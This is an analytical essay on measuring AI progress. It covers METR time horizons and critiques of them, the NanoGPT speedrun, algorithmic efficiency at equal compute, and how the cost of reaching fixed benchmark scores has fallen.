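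A handful of tasks can also have a large effect on a model's measured horizon. METR has published about 15% of its tasks, so models could have seen them in training. Leaving those tasks out changed most models' 50% horizons by 5 to 10%, but cut Opus 4.6's by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of that drop came from RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 had done far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. The high scores look genuine to METR because the model is strong at this type of work in general.

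In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its calculation that had made all the curves slightly too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older ones less, so the January figures slightly exaggerate the growth.

In November 2026 an independent analyst went back to the human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, took account of three things that METR's method ignores: people's failed attempts, the small number of attempts per task, and the guesswork in the estimated lengths. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less stable:

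- Including the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%.
- Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. METR averages only the successful times, and people who give up would often have needed longer than those who finish.
- If METR's testers were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals, by as much as individuals usually differ from one another, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3. A five-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about two hours to about twelve.

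An error that multiplies every task length by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, because it multiplies every model's horizon by that factor too. If every task really takes twice as long as METR estimates, GPT-4's horizon is 7 minutes and Opus 4.5's is 640 minutes, but the ratio between them is still 91.

An error that grows or shrinks with the length of the task is more serious. Suppose METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, who worked twice as fast as those who did the ten-minute tasks. A typical professional would then need 16 hours for a task that METR lists at eight. A model that progressed from ten-minute tasks to these would have doubled its task length 6.6 times rather than 5.6, and the true doubling time would be about 15% shorter than the measured one. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data.

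Kwa and colleagues had already seen an error of this kind on SWE-bench Verified. For models released in 2024, the time horizon doubled every 104 days on METR's tasks and about every 70 days on SWE-bench. The SWE-bench task lengths were estimates by engineers who hadn't solved the problems, and they underestimated the time needed for the easiest ones most. This made the measured horizons of the weaker, older models too short, so the growth appeared too fast.

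### Did progress speed up in 2024?

The 2025 paper already showed a possible speed-up. On HCAST and RE-Bench, horizons doubled about every six months for models from 2023 to early 2025, but about every three months for models from 2024 alone. Kwa and colleagues warned against extrapolating from so few models, and estimates for single years vary widely. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025, which would place most of the speed-up in 2025.

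Epoch AI's April 2026 study found a speed-up on an index of mathematics tests, the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, but not on its fourth measure, WeirdML. On a logarithmic scale, a constant doubling time gives a straight line, and a shorter doubling time makes the line steeper. Epoch AI fitted eight types of curve to the early part of each series, checked how well each type predicted the following six months, then added the next result and repeated the process.

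On the three measures where progress sped up, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted the results almost as well, so the study doesn't settle how fast models are now improving. It also doesn't isolate the cause of the speedup, because developers adopted long reasoning, heavier reinforcement learning and greater inference compute within the same few months.

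But the tests themselves could produce such a bend. METR's scale combines very easy tasks, which take less than about a minute, with much harder ones that take longer. Longer tasks usually have many steps, nearly all of which have to go right. If a model improves from 95% to 99% on each step, its score on single-step tasks rises by only 4 points, but its success rate on a task with 20 such steps rises from 36% to 82%. Harder tasks therefore separate models more sharply. Even if models improved at a steady rate, their measured progress could speed up as they moved from the easy set to the harder one, because the scale uses one slope for both sets.

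Some of METR's results fit this account. Success rates jump at the boundary between SWAA and HCAST, and Opus 4.6's horizon behaves oddly, as one would expect if a single curve cannot fit both short and long tasks. The ECI's newer reasoning benchmarks may create a similar discontinuity. If so, the bend in one measure does not independently confirm the bend in the other.

However, the join between METR's task sets is unlikely to be the whole explanation. GPT-4's horizon was already past the one-minute boundary in 2023, a year before the supposed change. Kwa and colleagues also found the three-month doubling time for 2024 without using the SWAA tasks, so the join between SWAA and HCAST cannot have produced it.

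Human completion time is also an uneven scale of difficulty for AI systems. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly as METR's formula assumes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

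The best models' time horizons passed through this easy range in 2024. GPT-4 was near the bottom of it, at 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was above it by February 2025, with a horizon of 60 minutes in version 1.1. The easy tasks may therefore account for part of the rapid growth in 2024.

That is probably not the only reason for fast growth, because horizons should then have grown more slowly once models were past 30 minutes, and they grew faster. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon doubled about every six months. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, released nine months later, it doubled about every four months, on tasks where each doubling was harder to achieve. Each rate depends on only two models, and the lengths of most of the long tasks are estimates. But cutting Opus 4.5's horizon by 30% to allow for overestimated lengths would still leave a doubling time of less than five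 months. Growth on METR's tasks therefore probably did speed up, although the change may have come later than 2024.

Epoch AI notes that its three accelerating measures mostly consist of verifiable tasks in programming and mathematics. They don't establish how far the trend extends to other kinds of tasks.

The data are even less reliable for predicting the future. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four plausible growth curves to the version 1.1 results. All four fit the past results about equally well, but their forecasts diverged sharply.

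### Does a doubled horizon mean doubled ability?

One task can be twice as long as another, but it doesn't follow that a model with twice the horizon is twice as able. People's working time may rise exponentially as tasks get harder for them, so that each equal step in difficulty multiplies the time by the same factor:

t = c·e^(k(d − a)),

where d is the difficulty of the task, a is the ability of the person doing it, and c and k are constants. A model of ability m, on the same scale, succeeds half the time on tasks with d = m. Its horizon is the time that people need for those tasks:

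h = c·e^(k(m − a)), so log h = k·m + a constant.

If this is right, when models' ability rises by a fixed amount each year, their time horizon multiplies by a fixed factor each year. The exponential curve on METR's chart would then come from the way human working time depends on difficulty, and would be compatible with linear progress in ability.

Experience with human tests supports the premise. A mathematics student may solve in an hour a problem that would take a schoolchild months of study, but few people would measure the difference in their ability by the ratio of those times. The times different people take on the same task also tend to differ by multiples rather than fixed amounts, and METR found that this described its own testers reasonably well.

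Treating hours as equal steps of ability also leads to odd conclusions. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. Counted in hours, that gain of 7 would be a larger advance than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it is a little over one of the nearly eight doublings since GPT-4.

"Exponential progress" on METR's chart and steady progress on the ECI can therefore be two descriptions of the same improvement. The difference in scale doesn't explain a shorter doubling time, because that makes the line steeper on the logarithmic scale too. The argument also doesn't prove that the logarithm of the horizon is the correct scale for ability. Fithian's flat stretch shows that equal steps on that scale are not equally hard for models. Hours may also be the better unit for some purposes. To an employer who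 pays by the hour, a 10-hour task may well be worth ten 1-hour tasks.

### Whose hours, and what kind of work

METR measures a task's length by how long it would take someone new to the project, such as a new employee or a freelancer. On a few real problems from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the models' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict. At those ratios, 27 hours of a newcomer's work would take an experienced maintainer about 1.5 to 5.5 hours.

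The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Kwa and colleagues checked the longer ones for 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources, unclear feedback or the need to coordinate with others in real time. These tasks averaged 3.2 of the features and none had more than 8, whereas writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Each additional feature lowered success rates by about 8 percentage points. Models improved about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the tidier half, so messiness seems to lower the horizon without slowing its growth, though this evidence doesn't cover tasks with more than 8 of the features. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons for real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than those extrapolated from METR's trend.

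METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies the same method to other fields, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. METR acknowledges that much of this data is less robust than the data for software. Horizons again grew roughly exponentially, but their lengths differed greatly between fields. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude, so no single number of hours can describe a model's general ability.

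The unit may also stop being useful for very long tasks. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. It wants tasks in which each step depends on earlier ones, such as debugging a complicated system. Cotra doubts that many tasks of this sort take months. One person might need a month to build an online shop, but a team could split the work into a checkout page, a stock system and other parts that each take days. If most long projects can be divided like this, a model that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might work through projects of almost any size, with other copies planning and assigning the parts.

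Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. One of her colleagues suggested measuring how long a task would take a large team instead of one person. A year of one person's work might then count as only a few weeks, and the longest horizons would grow more slowly than they do now.

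## What newer methods achieve with the same computing power

Claude Opus 4.5 can complete far longer tasks than GPT-4, but METR's time horizons don't adjust for how much computation went into either model. If newer models were better only because developers used more computation, someone with a fixed amount of it would be no better off in 2026 than in 2023. Researchers test this by comparing models that use the same amount of computation, and the result depends on whether they limit the computation for training a model or for running it.

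*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) reports that two of Meta's models, Llama 2 70B (2023) and Llama 3 8B (2024), perform about equally well. Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and learned from 2 trillion tokens. Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so each model needed between 7 and 8.5 × 10²³ operations. The newer model is therefore no improvement for a given amount of training computation, but it is a large improvement for a given amount of computation spent running the model. Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so Llama 3 8B needs only about a ninth as much to run.

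### The NanoGPT speedrun

One way to measure progress in training is to fix the hardware and the target result, then time the training. Jordan (2024), in *Modded-NanoGPT*, set up a public contest that does this, the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its prediction error on a fixed set of web text falls to 3.28. This error is the same quantity as the log-perplexity in OpenAI's record of its pretrained models. An error of 3.28 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among about 27 equally likely tokens. Contestants can change the model's design and the training method, but not the text. Because results vary from run to run, they must submit enough runs to show that the average meets the target (p < 0.01).

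The starting point was a 2024 reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, by the researcher Andrej Karpathy.

| Date | Record | Speed-up | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1 | Karpathy's baseline |
| October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | 1.8 | Muon, a new method of adjusting the parameters |
| November 2024 | 5.0 minutes | 9 | More efficient handling of earlier text |
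| January 2025 | 2.9 minutes | 15 | Many small changes |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 19 | Many small changes |
| June 2026 | 77.3 seconds | 35 | Changes by an AI research system |
| Before October 28, 2026 | 39.9 seconds | 68 | – |
| October 28, 2026 | 6.7 seconds | 403 | Looking up repeated text |

Jordan's list covers the records up to January 2025. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives the time for autumn 2025, and Backlist's *@ypwang61* (2026) gives the one for June 2026. Brunborg's *N-gram hinted language modeling* (2026) gives the last two.

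Most of the early speed-up came from learning more from each token. By February 2025 the record run used 0.73 billion tokens, about a fourteenth of the 10 billion in Karpathy's run, and took about a fifteenth of the time. Better software contributed less, although one upgrade of the programming library PyTorch cut the time from 13.1 minutes to 12.0. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates that changes that saved time without reducing the number of operations made training only about 1.1 times as fast over the contest's history.

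The latest record, Brunborg's, is of a different kind because the program looks up n-grams (short runs of consecutive tokens) in stored text and gives the model hints about what comes next. Brunborg calls this a larger improvement than all those since 2025 combined, which is true when improvements are measured as ratios (6.0 against 5.4) but not as seconds saved (33 against 174). Web text is very repetitive, so these lookups can replace much of what a small model would otherwise have to learn. A large model has already memorized many common phrases and would probably gain less.

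Other kinds of lookup do help larger models. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) let models search their own training data while answering, and found that this improved MMLU results about as much as using five times the training compute. But the search takes computation every time the model answers, so part of what a developer saves under a cap on training counts against a cap on running the model.

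The contest cannot show how its methods would work in a frontier model. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Kaliaperumal, more than 20,000 times as many as the contest's models. Jordan agrees that some of the methods are unlikely to work at scale. He tried the October 2024 version on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, for $233 instead of $576, a 2.5-fold saving. On the small model, the same version was about 3.5 times as fast as the baseline, so most, but not all, of the gain remained after a 12-fold increase in size. The contest also leaves out better training text and reinforcement learning, two of the main ways developers have improved models since 2023.

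The annual rate of progress implied by the records depends on the starting date. Gundlach counts from 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, and gets a gain of roughly 30-fold over seven years, or 1.6-fold a year. The same gain spread over the two years of the contest would be more than fivefold a year. The longer period seems fairer, because some early records used techniques published before the contest started. Including better training text, whose effect Gundlach infers mostly from Karpathy's experiments, would raise the 1.6-fold rate to about 2.2-fold.

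Brunborg's record alone would raise the rate from 1.6-fold to about 2.4-fold if one counts time instead of operations. The cost of training a GPT-2-level model has fallen 2.5-fold each year, according to Karpathy's figures (reproduced in Willison, 2026), but partly because hardware has become cheaper.

### Algorithmic efficiency at larger scales

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation it takes to reach a given level of performance. The figure over which Marcus corrected Mollick comes from an earlier study by Anson Ho and others, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). The study estimated that the computation needed halves every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year. Its data end in 2023, before reasoning models appeared.

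Ho and colleagues made a newer estimate in the 2025 paper that introduced the method behind the ECI. They assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b,

where k is the benefit of additional compute and b reflects the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). To estimate k, they used three generations of Llama models, because within each generation Meta applied the same methods and data to models of different sizes. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, and e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6.

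By this estimate, a developer could match a year-old result with a sixth of the compute. A developer that never increased its compute would still have gained about 0.3 units of capability a year, a little more than half the 0.55 units that the best models gained.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain, with a range from almost no improvement to 50-fold a year. Each Llama generation supplies only four models, and the choice of generation changes the central estimate from fourfold (Llama 2) to 20-fold (Llama 3.1). The estimates from all three generations imply that methods improved, but the rate is unclear.

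The formula also assumes that better methods save the same share of compute at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress* (Gundlach et al.) tested the main advances of 2012 to 2023 by experiment and found that this holds for most of them. But a few large advances, such as the switch to the transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models), saved a larger share in larger training runs. For runs of about 10¹⁸ operations, all the advances together cut the compute needed by a factor of 155 over the period, or about 1.6-fold a year.

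Part of the sixfold annual gain may be available only to developers who also train on increasingly large computers. A developer limited to 10¹⁸ operations would have gained much less from the same discoveries.

Frontier companies rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders must estimate it. In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates had usually been too high. If outsiders overestimate the compute of new models in particular, they underestimate how much methods have improved.

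Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so those Claude models used less than five times as much compute. In Ho and colleagues' formula, five times the compute adds 0.168 × log 5, or about 0.27 units, roughly a quarter of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. This fits Kaplan's view that better methods account for most of the recent growth in capabilities. However, only Anthropic can check its figures, and the compute total for a finished model leaves out the experiments that led to its methods. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

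### Equal compute and equal practice

A newer model may score higher at equal compute because its developer trained it more on the kind of question the test uses. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this "training on the test task" and asked how much of the apparent progress it explains. It involves no leaked answers, and they consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

They took 56 base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later stages that produce an assistant. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and the newest dated from June 2024. The researchers split them at November 2023, because around then developers began to describe mixing exercises into pretraining, or choosing training text by its effect on benchmark scores. They then fitted the equation

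accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

C is the training compute, c is the compute level below which models score at chance, r is the chance score, and α sets how fast accuracy rises with compute. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead in accuracy at equal compute.

Newer models led older ones by 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained every model on the same practice material before testing it, using either about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks or about 600,000 maths exercises. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and the lead almost vanished. In the table, ARC Challenge is a set of school science questions, unrelated to ARC-AGI.

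| Test | Newer models' lead, as released | After equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC Challenge, as multiple choice | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

Testers normally score ARC Challenge and HellaSwag by checking which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options. In that format, newer models had no significant lead on either test. Their lead on MMLU also shrank to less than a point when the researchers switched it to this format. The newer models had mainly become better at multiple choice, since they should have kept much of their lead if they had known more facts or memorised the questions.

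The researchers also created a similar lead artificially by giving some of the older models practice. Those models beat their own unpractised versions by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' original leads.

The practice removed the difference between old and new models but not the difference between small and large ones. Scores after practice still rose steadily with compute, which explained 99% of the variation on MMLU and 96% on GSM8K. The newer models did not regain their lead on MMLU even when they were trained with whichever setting suited them best.

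Practice gets more from the same compute, but developers could easily have given it to the older models too. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how far the best scores at each level of compute had risen since November 2023. After the models had equal practice, the rise was only about a sixth as large. Ho and colleagues' estimate of a sixfold annual gain comes from models as their developers released them, so it counts the effect of practice as an improvement in methods.

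These results don't apply directly to the models of 2025 and 2026. The study found similar patterns on five harder benchmarks and among 36 models that developers had trained to follow instructions, but all its models predate reasoning models, and none took more than 10²⁴ operations to train. Practice also used very little computing power compared with pretraining. Reinforcement learning can use a much larger share of a reasoning model's training compute, so giving GPT-4 the same practice as a 2026 model would take a lot of computing power and produce something close to a new model.

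The US mathematical olympiad requires full proofs, so familiarity with the multiple-choice format cannot explain the steep rise in models' scores on it. Extensive training on mathematics may explain much of the rise.

Zhang and colleagues, whose study also looked for leaked AIME answers, compared thousands of open models released between 2022 and March 2026. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed, then checked whether newer models exceeded it. That score hardly changed on four of six tests, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU). It kept rising on difficult competition maths, mainly among the models with the most compute.

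The testing procedure may have hidden some progress on the four tests with stable results, so those results may be weaker evidence against better methods than they appear. Zhang and colleagues followed an older public leaderboard, which scores those tests by the probability a model assigns to each option, without letting it reason first. Their limit for GPQA at 10²⁴ operations is 42%. Epoch AI got 74% to 80% on GPQA Diamond from gpt-oss, which is also in Zhang and colleagues' sample, though it may have taken more than 10²⁴ operations to train. At equal training compute, newer models may be no better at answering immediately but much better when they can reason first.

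### Models of equal size

Limiting the computing power used to run a model usually starts with limiting its size. Zhang and colleagues estimated the best scores that models with 13 billion parameters could reach at the beginning and end of the period their data covers. On the difficult maths problems, the estimate rose from 3% to 94%. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on factual knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear advantage. A small model can learn a procedure for solving equations, but it has limited room to store facts.

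MMLU-Pro scores have risen among models of the same size, while the limit at equal training compute has stayed stable, probably because developers now train small models on far more text. Llama 3 8B used more than eight times as much training compute as Llama 2 7B, although the two are nearly the same size. Same-size comparisons therefore overstate how much methods have improved, but they do show how capable a model of a given size users can run.

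A model that runs on a single consumer graphics card has to fit in the card's memory, which limits its size. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the best models that could run on a high-end gaming card matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier.

In 2024, researchers at Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest proposed a "densing law" that gives a rate for this kind of progress. They defined a model's density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its performance, divided by the model's actual number of parameters. The highest density doubled every three to four months, so a model could match a year-old one with about a tenth of the parameters. This rate depends on which benchmarks are used, and it too includes the effect of additional training.

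### Token limits and response times

Two models of the same size can use very different amounts of computation per answer, because one may write 500 tokens and the other 50,000. The computation for an answer is roughly proportional to the model's number of parameters times the number of tokens it writes. A 13-billion-parameter model that writes 20,000 tokens uses about as much as a 130-billion-parameter model that writes 2,000. The rise in maths scores from 3% to 94% at a fixed model size may therefore partly reflect longer answers.

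Testers can control for this by giving models of the same size the same token limit. The result then depends on the limit, because a reasoning model may run out of tokens before it answers if the limit is low and win easily if it is high. Testing at several limits is therefore more informative than testing at one.

More computation can also raise the score of an unchanged model. Kaliaperumal tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 school maths problems. It solved 58 when it gave one answer to each problem, and 62 when it gave four and the most common one counted. That difference could be chance, but at least one of its sampled answers was correct on 79 problems, so a better way of choosing among them would have raised the score further.

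Launch announcements rarely compare models at equal running compute. OpenAI gives each model's highest score at any reasoning setting, which is useful for comparing the best available models but not for comparing models at equal compute. On ExploitGym, where models try to turn known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 30.3%, and that Astra used substantially fewer tokens. This suggests that Astra is more efficient, but OpenAI does not publish the sizes of its models, and a larger model can use more compute even when it generates fewer tokens.

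Response time is a worse guide to computation than the number of tokens. A company that runs a model for customers can deliver answers sooner, without using less computation, by spreading each request over more chips or serving fewer customers on each chip. Astra's Fast mode, for example, is up to twice as fast and costs twice as much. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task and Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes, in what OpenAI calls latency simulations. Astra's shorter time does not by itself show that it used less computation. Time tracks computation fairly well in the NanoGPT speedrun because every contestant uses the same eight chips.

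The 40 and 75 minutes do not measure how much computation either model used, because time on a computer task also includes waiting for programs and web pages. A better harness can also shorten that time. OpenAI updated its harness when it released Astra, and attributes a 1.9-fold speed-up on another test, Mind2Web, to the new model and harness together.

### Small models trained on larger models' outputs

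Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. This doesn't distort comparisons that limit the computing power used to run a model, because the small model runs without the large one. When a comparison limits the computing power used for training, the result depends on whether it counts the large model's computation.

Suppose a developer uses 10²⁵ operations to train a large model and 10²³ to train a small one that learns from it. If the small model matches an older model that took 10²⁴ operations, it appears to be ten times as efficient. But the two training runs together used about ten times as much computation as the older model. If the large model helps to train 100 small ones, its training adds 10²³ operations to each one's total, and each small model then requires a fifth as much computation as the older model.

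Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate for this reason. Zhang and colleagues included Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 families, whose developers used larger models to train smaller ones, but counted only each base model's own pretraining. Some of the rise in small models' maths scores may therefore depend on computation that their comparison leaves out. Someone who downloads one of these models benefits without having to do that computation, but a laboratory with a fixed total budget would have to train the large model first or get its outputs from someone else.

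## What the same result costs

A company that pays for a model's answers rarely knows how much computation went into them, but it knows what it paid. Money is therefore a convenient unit for measuring whether the same resources buy more than they did in 2023. The result depends on whether a study measures the price per token, the cost per attempt or the cost per success, because these can move in different directions.

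### Price per token, cost per attempt and cost per success

Developers usually pay by the token, but models differ in how many tokens they need for a task. In November 2026 Meta's Muse Ember and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 both cost $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written, and both scored 36 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) reports that Haiku cost $0.41 per task and Ember $0.14. Ember wrote about a third as many tokens, and its price was 60% lower for cached input, which is text the model has already processed and reads again. Cached input makes up most of the cost when a model works through a task in many steps.

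The cost of an attempt can mislead too, because some attempts fail and someone may have to find out which. On average,

cost per success = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / success rate.

Take two invented models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | $0.40 | $1.00 |
| Success rate | 50% | 95% |
| Cost per success, if checking is free | $0.80 | $1.05 |
| Cost per success, if each check costs $2 | $4.80 | $3.16 |

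Model A is cheaper if checking is free, as it nearly is when software can test the result. B becomes cheaper once a check costs more than about 27 cents, because each success takes two checks with A and little more than one with B. If a person has to spend $2 worth of time checking each attempt, B is much cheaper.

These are averages over many tasks, so A's user can't count on getting any particular task done for $0.80. GPT-5 failed some of METR's tasks on every attempt, and repeating a cheap attempt doesn't help with those.

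Most published figures are costs per attempt. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) defined its cost per task as the total cost of running the index divided by the number of tasks, including those the model failed. Readers can't convert this to a cost per success, because an index score of 36 doesn't mean the model succeeded at 36% of the tasks. The conversion is easy on a test with a simple success rate. OpenAI's o3 attempted 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles for $6,677 and scored 82.8%, as Willison reported in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*. That is about $17 per attempt and $20 per puzzle solved.

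### How fast the price of a fixed score has fallen

In 2025 Epoch AI picked scores that well-known models had reached on six benchmarks and tracked the lowest price per token of a model that matched each score. The price fell by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. For GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, it fell 40-fold a year.

These rates depend heavily on a few prices. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and Microsoft's Phi 4, which scored higher on GPQA Diamond, cost $0.12 in December 2024. That is a 312-fold fall in 21 months, or about 27-fold a year. Epoch AI's figure of 40-fold a year comes from a line fitted to six prices. The line starts at $53, above GPT-4's actual price, and ends at $0.08, below Phi 4's. The fastest rates cover short periods. The price of matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond fell from $7.50 to $0.12 in seven months, or nearly 900-fold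 a year based on the fitted line. Epoch AI warned that such rates might not last.

GPT-4's result on GPQA Diamond is also a low score to match, at 33% in Epoch AI's data compared with 25% for guessing. On MMLU, where GPT-4 scored 86%, the price of matching it fell about 16-fold a year. Phi 4 is the cheapest model in several of the comparisons, and earlier Phi models were among the models that did worse on newly written arithmetic problems than on familiar ones. If Phi 4's scores are similarly inflated, the price of real ability fell more slowly than these comparisons suggest.

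Counting tokens instead of pricing them one at a time gives a slower fall. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run a whole benchmark, by multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest price on offer at the time. Their data run from April 2024 to November 2025 and include 93 models on GPQA Diamond. They fitted the equation

log(cost of the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × (log-odds of the score) + β₂ × time,

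in which β₂ shows how fast the cost changes when the score stays the same. They left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, since a careful buyer would not choose it.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7 a year on OTIS Mock AIME (5.3 to 25.9). Their estimate for SWE-bench Verified is 4.7, but with only 13 data points the interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the cost may have risen. They think their rates are lower than Epoch AI's partly because reasoning models write many more tokens, and partly because their own data start later and include more models.

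The cost of reaching high scores fell much faster than the cost of reaching low ones. On GPQA Diamond, it fell 31-fold a year in the top band of scores and 1.7-fold a year in the bottom band. When models first reach a score, only one or two expensive ones can do it, so the cost has further to fall.

Epoch AI has since moved towards the lower estimates. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (Epoch AI, 2026) says that Epoch's own price study "isn't ideal evidence", because it ignored reasoning models and is probably unusually vulnerable to contamination. The article estimates that the cost of the same result falls "very roughly" 5-fold to 10-fold a year. In April 2025 o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, and in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. The number of tokens fell almost ninefold but the cost only about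 threefold, so the price per token must have nearly tripled even though the same result cost less.

Token prices in general have fallen more slowly than the cost of reaching a fixed score. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. The rest of the fall in the cost of a given score comes from cheap models reaching scores that once required expensive ones, and from models that need fewer tokens.

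A cheap model may match an expensive one on some tests but fall well short on others, so how much the price of the same result has fallen depends on the task. GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's budget model of July 2026, cost a fifth as much per token as GPT-5.5, the company's best model eleven weeks earlier. By Kaliaperumal's count of OpenAI's own results, Luna beat GPT-5.5 on 7 of 10 tests of agentic and professional work but only 9 of 23 tests overall. On a test of recalling details from long texts, Luna scored 41.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.5%.

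### Better methods, cheaper hardware and competition

The price of reaching a given score can fall because models need less computation, because computation gets cheaper, or because sellers accept a smaller profit. To separate these causes, Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If one company charges far more than the computation costs, another can offer the same model for less, so the prices of these models should contain little profit. They therefore assumed that changes in competition did not affect the price trend for open-weight models, and divided that trend by the yearly gain from cheaper hardware.

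| Yearly fall in cost at a fixed score | GPQA Diamond | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Open-weight models, after removing cheaper hardware | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |

On this reasoning, better methods cut costs about threefold a year and cheaper hardware about 1.4-fold. The difference between the first two rows, which could reflect competition, is small for GPQA Diamond (1.2-fold) but large for OTIS Mock AIME (2.5-fold). Falling profits should affect a model's price on every test, so the uneven gap suggests that the two rows also differ for other reasons. For example, closed models may have improved faster at mathematics.

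Gundlach and colleagues assume that hardware improvements cut the cost of a given amount of computation by 30% a year, but the title of the study they cite refers to performance per dollar rising by 30%, which would be a 23% fall in cost. Using 23% would raise the estimate for GPQA Diamond from 3.2-fold to 3.5-fold, well within its confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

The choice of models matters far more. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, not just those that beat earlier ones on score or cost, the cost of the same GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, and removing the hardware gain left no improvement. They argue that developers build many models for other purposes, such as speed, so a model can be poor value on one benchmark and still represent progress. The threefold figure therefore applies to buyers who always switch to the best-value model.

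"Better methods" here includes distillation, better training data and longer training of small models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times as much computation in training can cut the computation needed to run a model to about a tenth.

### The best score at each cost

Someone choosing a model needs to see score and cost together. Artificial Analysis published these figures in November 2026 (the words in brackets are reasoning settings):

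| Model | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Ember (xhigh) | 34 | $0.12 |
| Muse Ember (max) | 36 | $0.14 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (max) | 36 | $0.41 |
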